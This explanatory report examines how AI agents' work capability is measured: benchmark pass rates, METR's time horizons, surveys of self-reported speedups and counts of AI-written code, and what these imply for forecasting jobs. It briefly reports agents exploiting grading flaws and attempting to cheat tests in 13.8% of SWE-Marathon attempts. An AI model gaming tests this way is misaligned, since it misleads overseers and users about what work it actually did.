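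Clients' projects were worth about $600 on average, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each. Failed attempts also cost money, so a low success rate can make an agent expensive even when each attempt is cheap. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 every time and succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, each success would cost about $950, not counting the cost of paying someone to sort the good work from the bad. Actual spending was lower because most projects finished under the limit, and a sensible customer would give the agent only the kinds of project it does well.

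GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, gives far higher scores. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws on the work of professionals in 44 occupations across nine sectors, with an average of 14 years' experience. Evaluators compare a model's product with an expert's and judge which is better or whether they tie. Gizmodo reported that at launch in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons on a set of 220 tasks, GPT-5 38.8% and the older GPT-4o 12.4%. Models did particularly well in some occupations, including software development. Later models passed 50%, and the best reached about 74%. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, so the published scores may lag behind what the newest models can do.

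### Why the results diverge

A forecaster could use GDPval to argue that AI already matches most experts, or Epoch AI's test to argue that it can't finish a single task. Some of the disagreement comes from how good the work has to be, which depends on the employer. Fortune (2026) described an MIT study that graded AI's work on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant useful without edits. Models reached a 7 on roughly 65% of tasks in late 2025, but their chance of reaching a 9, which meant superior work, never exceeded 50%.

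Epoch AI's standard is especially demanding because it counts a task as automated only when the work meets every requirement. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. At 97% per requirement, it will succeed 54% of the time. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest how a model could go from finishing almost no tasks to finishing half of them without a dramatic change in ability.

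GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI's work with a professional's, so the type of work probably explains more of the difference between their results than the standard does. Many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require 3D modeling, animation or audio software, which agents still operate badly. Scale AI found that agents first succeeded mostly at things like logos, sound effects and reports, which they could create from a simple request, and failed when projects required complicated editing or had precise instructions. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, which is a problem for forecasts that use time horizons.

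The choice of grader can also change the result. To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the 6.3% that human evaluators gave it. One project shows how this can happen. A client wanted a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator with a crude 3D model that didn't match it. An evaluator could catch these flaws only by opening the 3D file.

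In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch AI's results from that month don't necessarily contradict this claim, since a product can compare well with typical professional work and still need corrections before a particular employer will use it. But only that employer's standard determines whether someone has to stay to make the corrections.

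### What a pass rate is good for

Benchmarks are most useful for comparing models and tracking their progress. Even the Center for AI Safety's unreliable AI judge ranked models in nearly the same order as people did. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra 62 points on its index of coding agents, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and seven ahead of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer choosing a tool could reasonably start with this index, although GPT-5.6 Sol did better on one of its component tests.

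Model rankings are less dependable when the type of work changes. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, yet it finished 17 points behind on Epoch AI's own work. Developers can train models for the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a student to pass a college entrance exam.

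A forecaster would need to know how much of the working week resembles the benchmark to turn a pass rate into a share of jobs. SWE-bench Verified contains small, well-described problems with existing tests, and each counts equally whether it would take a person ten minutes or two days. Suppose a developer spends ten hours of a 40-hour week on such problems and an agent can solve 80% of them. If the other 20% are the difficult ones and take up half of those ten hours, the agent saves five hours. Checking its fixes might take two hours, which would reduce the saving to three hours, or 7.5% of the week.

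Even a task that AI has fully mastered may not match anyone's job. In the same month that Epoch AI reported handing part of its chart-making to AI, it was still growing, and Mantell and Stewart listed design among the areas where it was hiring.

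## Measuring agents by the length of task they can finish

Pass rates don't account for how long tasks take, so METR, which ran the study of maintainers' decisions, also measures an agent's time horizon. This is the length of task that METR predicts the agent will complete with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert needs. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent may need only 20 minutes, so its horizon measures how difficult a task it can manage, not how long it can work alone.

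METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper's chart of horizons against models' release dates became famous, and the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) mention the comparison in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. The chart measures tasks by how long they take people, and employers pay for labor by the hour, so readers can easily mistake it for a timetable for replacing workers.

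### How METR calculates a time horizon

The current collection, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. In one task, the agent has to write code for graphics chips to speed up a program that executes trades. This takes human programmers about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

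METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For the 29% of tasks without valid times, often because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate.

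Each agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes in case the agent exploited a flaw in the grading. Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by the same amount. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that best fit the results, and gives less weight to individual tasks that have many similar ones in the collection. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate:

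*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, or a tenth as long. Together these imply a *β* of about 0.6, and the formula gives other points on the same curve:

| Length of task for a human expert | Opus 4.6's predicted chance of success |
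|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The 5-minute and 40-hour figures are extrapolations that METR has not published. The collection has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is no data to fix the curve at 40 hours. The 95% figure is also doubtful because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter everywhere.

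METR showed how much this matters by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better record, because a steeper curve now fit the results. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. With those values, the formula puts the chance of completing a 40-hour task at about one in five and the 95% horizon at more than 20 minutes, so a few failures on trivial tasks can change the 95% horizon fourfold.

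The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and the agent's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. This consistency is better for employers than random failure, because they can learn which tasks to hand over, but it also means that running the agent again after a failure often won't help.

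### How fast horizons have grown

METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then seemed to speed up. The LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and estimated that horizons had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. Another LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, used only the newest models and calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months. That pace would multiply horizons by ten each year, while the old rate would roughly triple them. The post warned that the faster pace could be an artifact of the tasks METR chose, since AI companies put disproportionate effort into coding. It predicted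 a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

Forecasters who expected the older trend to continue were soon wrong. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would rise from about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, to about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called her January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, however, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

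### Why the trend is more reliable than the values

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its method. Its fitting program had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat, which inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

A model's horizon can depend heavily on which tasks are included. When METR left out publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 tasks in the range that decided leading models' scores. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning work, which companies deliberately train models to do. Training on such tasks could raise a model's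 horizon without improving its other programming as much, though the critique doesn't accuse companies of targeting METR's chart.

The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest tasks probably rank as longest partly because their lengths are overestimated, and one correction for this cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 38 minutes. METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, which creates an error in the opposite direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28–47%.

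In the same analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. This makes sense because if METR overestimated every task's length by half, every model's horizon would be too long by half, but the growth rate would be the same. An error that grew with task length could still distort the trend. For example, METR may have used stronger experts for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

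Even if every task were timed perfectly, equal jumps on the chart may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult. Below and above that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same pattern.

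### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, agents were completing most of the tasks METR could give them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded collection as nearly saturated only weeks after its release. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

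Tests with longer tasks have given very different impressions of what agents can do. In April 2026, METR published early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents completed some coding tasks that would take people weeks, including reimplementing a 16,000-line program. In June, *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading agents solved fewer than 30% of 20 very long tasks in software engineering and related fields. Agents also tried to cheat the tests in 13.8% of attempts. MirrorCode's agents were recreating existing software, which gave them a clear target, as GCC did for Carlini's compiler. The difficulty of a task for an agent evidently depends on more than its length.

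METR updated its time-horizon measure on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Performance on tasks that a program can check was still improving exponentially.

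Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such work too. METR rated the newer Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

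### Why an eight-hour horizon isn't a working day

METR gives three reasons why an agent with an eight-hour horizon could not automate all jobs. The first is that the experts it times know little about the project before they start, like new hires or freelancers. A regular employee who knows the code could finish sooner. If a task takes a contractor eight hours but takes the program's maintainer only two, an agent that completes it saves the employer two hours at most.

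METR's tasks also cover a narrow range of work. This matters less for programmers than for other professions, but horizons could still differ greatly within programming. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons themselves differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. In some fields the measure may not work at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite two findings that the time humans take on a task poorly predicts AI success, one from METR's research on understanding videos and the other from a 2026 study of a broad range of work tasks. The Center for AI Safety likewise found that agents did no worse on longer freelance projects.

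METR's third reason is that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. They have complete instructions and a result that a program can grade, whereas employees deal with other people and pursue goals that are hard to score. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and even worse when people judged the work. In August 2025, for example, METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests for 38% of a set of real software issues, but none of the changes METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

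Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. Employees on a project that lasts months talk to colleagues and get feedback from a manager, but METR pointed out in January 2026 that none of its tasks involves an exchange with a person. If an AI had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could replace an employee who gets the usual feedback or one who works entirely alone. METR said its data can't settle that question, so anyone who equates a 2,000-hour horizon with a year of an employee's work is making an assumption.

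### Demands for higher reliability

Some critics want METR to report the length of task that agents complete 99% of the time, because no employer would keep a programmer who failed half of the assigned tasks. METR replies that this would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could change the result. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass all 50 tasks in a 50-task test about 61% of the time, so even a perfect score could not establish 99% reliability. For Opus 4.6, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, which mostly reflects those occasional failures on trivial tasks.

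METR also argues that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so the trend at 99% probably is too. Over short periods, though, the 50% and 80% horizons can grow at different rates. When METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to the chart in December 2025, the model's 50% horizon was well above earlier models', but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, slightly below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon caught up, partly because METR had corrected its method. METR's argument is reasonable as a claim about growth over several years, but it doesn't help an employer who needs to know how long a task an agent can do reliably today.

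How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a programmer four hours, an agent succeeds half the time, and the programmer redoes the work whenever the agent fails. If checking takes half an hour, the programmer spends an average of two and a half hours on the task, saving more than a third of the time. If checking takes two hours, the agent saves nothing. If it succeeded 80% of the time, it would save an average of 1.2 hours even with the two-hour check. An agent that fails half the time can therefore be worth using when its mistakes are easy to spot, but a much more reliable one may not be when a mistake could go unnoticed and corrupt customers' records.

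### What happens inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, described how the company's own researchers use agents. Agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If their success rate falls with task length as gradually as Opus 4.6's did, their 50% horizon would be about two hours. Results varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reported that over six months, more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

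In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that data like these show the famous charts are badly misleading. Because METR has not measured many of the newest models, Naam used horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At 80% success, these horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. For September, Naam compares an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models with a figure from OpenAI that works out at about 12 minutes.

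The comparison is less damaging to METR than it looks. The long horizons were converted from another index, and METR itself had warned against trusting values above 16 hours. Some of the tasks that researchers assign may be impossible, whereas people have completed most of METR's. Estimated task lengths are also shorter when they are based on someone who knows the project, so a two-hour task at OpenAI may be harder than a two-hour task in METR's collection. But other employers also assign vague tasks to people who know the business, so for a forecast about jobs, OpenAI's figures are the better guide to what agents can do at work, even though they come from one unusual employer.

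Epoch AI instead started with finished code and estimated how much human effort it represents. It examined changes merged into the public codebase of OpenAI's Codex from April 2025 to June 2026. For each change, three AI models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to reproduce it without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and divided the hours among the days the contributor had worked on the change. The results below cover 41 core contributors, and only the days when they contributed code.

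| Quarter | Days of work counted | Worth at least 12 hours without AI | Worth at least 24 hours without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No unaided person could do more than 24 hours of work in a day, so the last column suggests that agents made a real difference. The rise in early 2026 also coincided with rapid growth in METR's horizons. Yet on about three-quarters of the days in the latest quarter, the work would have taken less than 12 hours without an agent, even though these engineers were building their company's own coding agent.

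Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or chosen simpler designs, and nobody would have paid what it would cost for people to write some of the code. The estimates are also imprecise. The highest of the three for a typical change was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch AI had no record of true times to check them against. If the estimates tend to be too high, they could push many ordinary days past 12 hours, but that alone would not explain why the share of such days grew.

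The Codex study doesn't measure a time horizon, because a 24-hour day might consist of one large change or a dozen small ones, and an engineer may have guided the agent throughout. The study is evidence that people with agents can merge more code, but it doesn't show how much of that code was released to users or whether OpenAI needed fewer engineers.

### What the trend can support in a forecast

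METR's trend is useful for estimating when agents might manage longer programming tasks of the kind it tests. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the trend to tasks that take a skilled person a week, a month or a year. Its authors describe the dates as extrapolations and not as a forecast of when AI will replace software products. A simpler version of the calculation starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026:

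| 50% horizon | Date if horizons double every 4.3 months | Date if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | September 2026 | February 2027 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | September 2028 | May 2030 |

If Opus 4.6's true horizon was six hours, each date comes one doubling later, or four to seven months. The choice of growth rate matters much more for the distant dates, and growth may not stay exponential. METR notes an argument that horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that could do everything a person can would have an infinite horizon, but says there is little data on how this would happen. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown instead, which is no better established.

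The gap between tests and real work would delay the dates further. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if Naam's ratio stayed constant, agents would reach each horizon in real work 22 to 35 months later than on METR's tasks. If the ratio keeps growing, as Naam finds, the delay would lengthen over time because the trend for real work is slower. Four months of data from one company is not enough to show whether the ratio will stay constant or keep growing.

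Doubling the 50% horizon can also improve reliability only slightly. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.6's, doubling it from 12 hours to 24 raises the chance of completing a 12-hour task from 50% to only 60%. Reaching 95% on that task would take about seven doublings, or two and a half years at the faster rate. With the steeper curve from METR's experiment on easy tasks, it would take fewer than five doublings. Employers who need reliable work could wait years for it after the 50% horizon passes the length of their tasks.

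To forecast employment from these dates, a forecaster needs to know what share of programmers' paid time goes to tasks that someone can describe in advance and hand over whole. METR's collection can't provide that figure because it contains only such tasks. The forecaster also has to make assumptions about how the time saved would affect how much software is shipped and how many people are employed.

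A software company could test agents on a sample of its own past work, have its own staff judge the results, and still use METR's doubling time to decide when to repeat the test. At 4.3 months per doubling, a year-old result is nearly three doublings out of date.

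## Self-reported speedups and counts of AI-written code

Benchmarks and time horizons measure what agents do on their own. To learn how agents affect their users, forecasters often rely on the users' own estimates or on companies' announcements of how much of their code AI now writes. Both kinds of figure bear on the third claim in the chain from demonstration to job forecast, which is that workers who use agents finish their tasks faster.

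A programmer who claims to be ten times faster may mean that one script took an hour instead of ten. The claim may instead be that all of the programmer's coding goes ten times faster, in which case the overall speedup depends on how much of the job is coding. If coding took up half of the week, the same work would now take 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of a week, so the programmer would be only about 1.8 times as fast overall. The programmer may also be making the much stronger claim that a month's work is now worth ten times as much to the employer.

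### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked them one question about how AI had changed the time their tasks took and three about the value of their work to themselves, their team or its leaders. For example, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to match the value of their last month's work, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

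The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed, while the median gains in value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, because people use AI for things that are slow to do by hand but not very important, and it was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. On one value question, the median was 1.3x for March 2025, in retrospect, and 2x for March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5x by March 2027.

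METR designed two of its questions to have matching answers. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to do last month's work should also say that they would have produced half as much value last month without it. The answers were only roughly consistent, with a meaningful discrepancy between them.

METR recruited survey respondents through GitHub, X, university and conference directories, and its own staff and their professional contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among staff and their contacts. About 70% of respondents were paid, with an average payment of $200. METR warns of plausibly significant selection bias, since people who finish a long survey about AI may have thought about it a lot or have unusual views. Respondents who used AI more also reported larger gains, so if heavy users were more likely to respond, the medians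 are too high for programmers in general.

Respondents may also have misjudged their own gains. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that knowing the result made their estimates more accurate, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may differ from that of other respondents.

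METR examined in detail the answers of the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results of the work in two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain. It found two others' accounts of how they used agents somewhat hard to believe. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity, not value. It had too little information to judge the last two. These checks are a good reason to distrust the most dramatic personal accounts, which are also the most likely to spread online. They don't help much in judging the median, because it would be about the same if all seven had answered 3x.

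The survey also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of that month's salary. This is consistent with a large perceived benefit, but METR considers it weak evidence. Claude estimated the salaries from respondents' employers and locations, and some people offered more than their entire estimated pay. Workers are also the wrong people to ask, because most of the extra value goes to their employers. METR recommends surveying managers in future.

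### Three kinds of uplift

METR explains the difference between speed and value by pointing out that people change what they do once AI makes some tasks quicker. It distinguishes three kinds of uplift, the factor by which AI raises a worker's speed or the value of the work. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the set of tasks that a person would do without it. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the person's current set of tasks would take without AI. Uplift in value compares what the person's work is worth with and without AI, when they can choose the best set of tasks in each case. Under some simplifying assumptions:

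uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week and AI helps with only one task, building a dashboard. The dashboard would take 20 hours by hand and takes one hour with AI, but it is worth only as much as two hours of the analyst's ordinary work. Without AI, the analyst would not build it. With AI, the analyst gives up one hour of ordinary work for something worth two, so the 20x speedup produces a gain equal to one hour of ordinary work.

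| Kind of uplift | Calculation for the week | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On old tasks | 40 ÷ 40 | 1.00x |
| In value | (39 + 2) ÷ 40 | 1.025x |
| On new tasks | (39 + 20) ÷ 40 | 1.475x |

The analyst could truthfully report doing 59 hours of work in a 40-hour week, but the employer would have gained only 2.5%.

The inequality holds because workers with AI can always repeat their old tasks and use the time saved to do more of them. If they choose a different mix, it must be worth at least as much, so value rises by at least the uplift on old tasks. Workers without AI could match the value of the new work by doing every new task by hand, but they could usually produce something equally valuable in less time. The time needed to redo the new tasks therefore overstates the gain. Economists have known this since 1924 from studying price indexes, where shoppers change what they buy when prices change.

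Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the inequality for a worker who has a fixed amount of time and chooses tasks to get the most value from it. They assume that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much. In practice, workers choose tasks based on how much they think AI helps, and they may be wrong. To learn how AI works, they may also use it on tasks where it is still slow, and their employer may not reward the most valuable work. METR says that such problems could reverse the inequality. For example, a programmer who overestimates AI might switch to tasks where it hinders them.

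The three measures differ more when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. In METR's example, an engineer spends half the day writing documents and half writing pull requests, and the value of the work is the square root of the product of the two counts. If AI doubles the engineer's speed on pull requests alone, the uplift is 33% on old tasks, 41% in value and 50% on new tasks. If AI makes pull requests five times faster, the uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

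Uplift on old tasks is the most relevant of these to replacing workers, because it determines how much labor a firm would need for the work it already does. With pull requests five times faster, the engineer could finish the old work in 60% of the time, so a firm that wanted no additional work done could cut 40% of the hours. A forecaster who used the uplift on new tasks would predict a 67% cut. But people describing how AI has changed their work naturally think of the tasks they do now.

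METR uses "Cadillac tasks" to mean tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the example of spending five minutes a day on literature reviews with ChatGPT that would take eight hours by hand. This looks like 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but nobody would have spent eight hours on the reviews. Cunningham compares this to a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who then spends 1% of their income on gold objects would have needed about twice that income to buy everything they now buy at the old gold price, but they could have bought steel objects instead.

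Cadillac tasks, which are low-value tasks that people take on only once AI makes them easy, can make the uplift on new tasks exceed the gain in value by any amount. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that such tasks are common and partly explain why workers report being two to ten times more productive while economic growth remains modest. One of the two had built almost no personal apps before a model could produce a working one on the first try, and then began building them. The fact that so few were built earlier suggests that the apps weren't worth much.

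### What a share of AI-written code measures

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging by May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The share was over 90% in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), a Brazilian report on an amendment to Anthropic's stock market prospectus. These figures measure how much of the code Claude wrote, but engineers still direct and review much of that work.

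The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much human work has disappeared. If AI writes 90% of the code, people might be writing a tenth as much as before, with the total unchanged, or they might be writing as much as ever, with AI adding nine times that amount. The first case could threaten jobs if typing code was most of the work, but in the second, AI hasn't taken over any of the code that people used to write.

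Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. According to TecStudio, the figure had passed 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter, and the company again stressed that it measured volume.

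The two sets of figures are consistent only if Claude's share is well above the thresholds that Anthropic announced. If people had produced 10% of 45 times the old volume, each engineer would have written 4.5 times as much code without Claude as in 2024. That is hard to believe of a company where one employee reported writing no code for about five months. For people to write no more than they did in 2024, Claude's share would have to be at least 1 − 1/45, or about 98%. Otherwise, some code that other software generated must have been counted as human-written.

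Some of the extra code is clearly useful to users. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it didn't replace four years of an engineer's employment.

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. If respondents answered the question as worded, their estimate is close to uplift on old tasks, and the true gain in value should be at least as large. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are thinking of the tasks they now do with AI, which would inflate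 their answers. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower and, as The Decoder notes, cites METR's research on overestimation. Even so, Anthropic suggests in its essay that as today's models spread, a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. A fourfold gain that Anthropic considers too high doesn't support a tenfold reduction in staff.

### Does eight times the code mean twice the research?

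Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has used the eightfold figure to estimate how much more research each person at Anthropic produces. Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, such as planning experiments and discussing results, and combines them with a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1−*β*)

If the amount of code increases by a factor of *M* and the amount of other work stays the same, research output increases by a factor of *M*^*β*, where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding, so eight times as much code gives √8 (about 2.83) times as much research output.

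To test the objection that other work could be a bottleneck, Kwa varies the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The result hardly changes, because Kwa starts from how much code people merged rather than how fast they can write it. If every unit of research needed fixed amounts of code and other work, researchers would have a use for at most twice as much code, because they could only double their other work even if coding took no time. They merged eight times as much, which suggests that they found the extra code worth having. This reasoning assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly.

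The estimate also depends on the new code being comparable to the old. Kwa calculates that it falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than important code. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers' pull requests were about 1.8 times as long when they could use AI, although the sample was small and the true factor could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Researchers might also write code because it is fun or because AI makes it easy. Kwa has seen METR staff redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check.

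| Assumption | Research output |
|---|---|
| Half of time spent coding | 2.83x |
| Code and other work replace each other poorly (elasticity of 0.5) | 2.75x |
| Code and other work replace each other easily (elasticity of 2) | 2.91x |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more | 2.33–2.66x |
| The same, with code 1.83 times as long | 1.84–2.08x |
| A third of time spent coding | 2.00x |
| Only 2.5 times as much real code | 1.58x |

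The last two rows apply Kwa's basic formula to different inputs. Kwa assumed that coding takes half of the time because that was roughly the median of what colleagues considered reasonable. If coding takes a third of the time, the estimate barely reaches 2x before any discount for wordy or useless code.

Kwa thinks the problems with the data probably aren't large enough to bring the result below 2x, and favors an estimate of about 2.5x. Wordier code doesn't easily explain the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code as the amount per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush agrees that a doubling is plausible but objects to drawing so much from a single measure. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Rush argues, the real increase is closer to 2.5x and the argument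 "falls apart". Rush also questions who belongs in the average, because Anthropic counts everyone who contributed code in the previous 12 months. Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement by recording how its researchers spend their time and checking how much of a sample of merged code proved useful.

In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI's effect on the company's overall pace of progress was "well short of" a doubling. This doesn't contradict Kwa, because AI progress depends on computing power as well as labor. Under one formula that Kwa cites, making researchers 2.83 times as productive would make progress only 1.77 times as fast.

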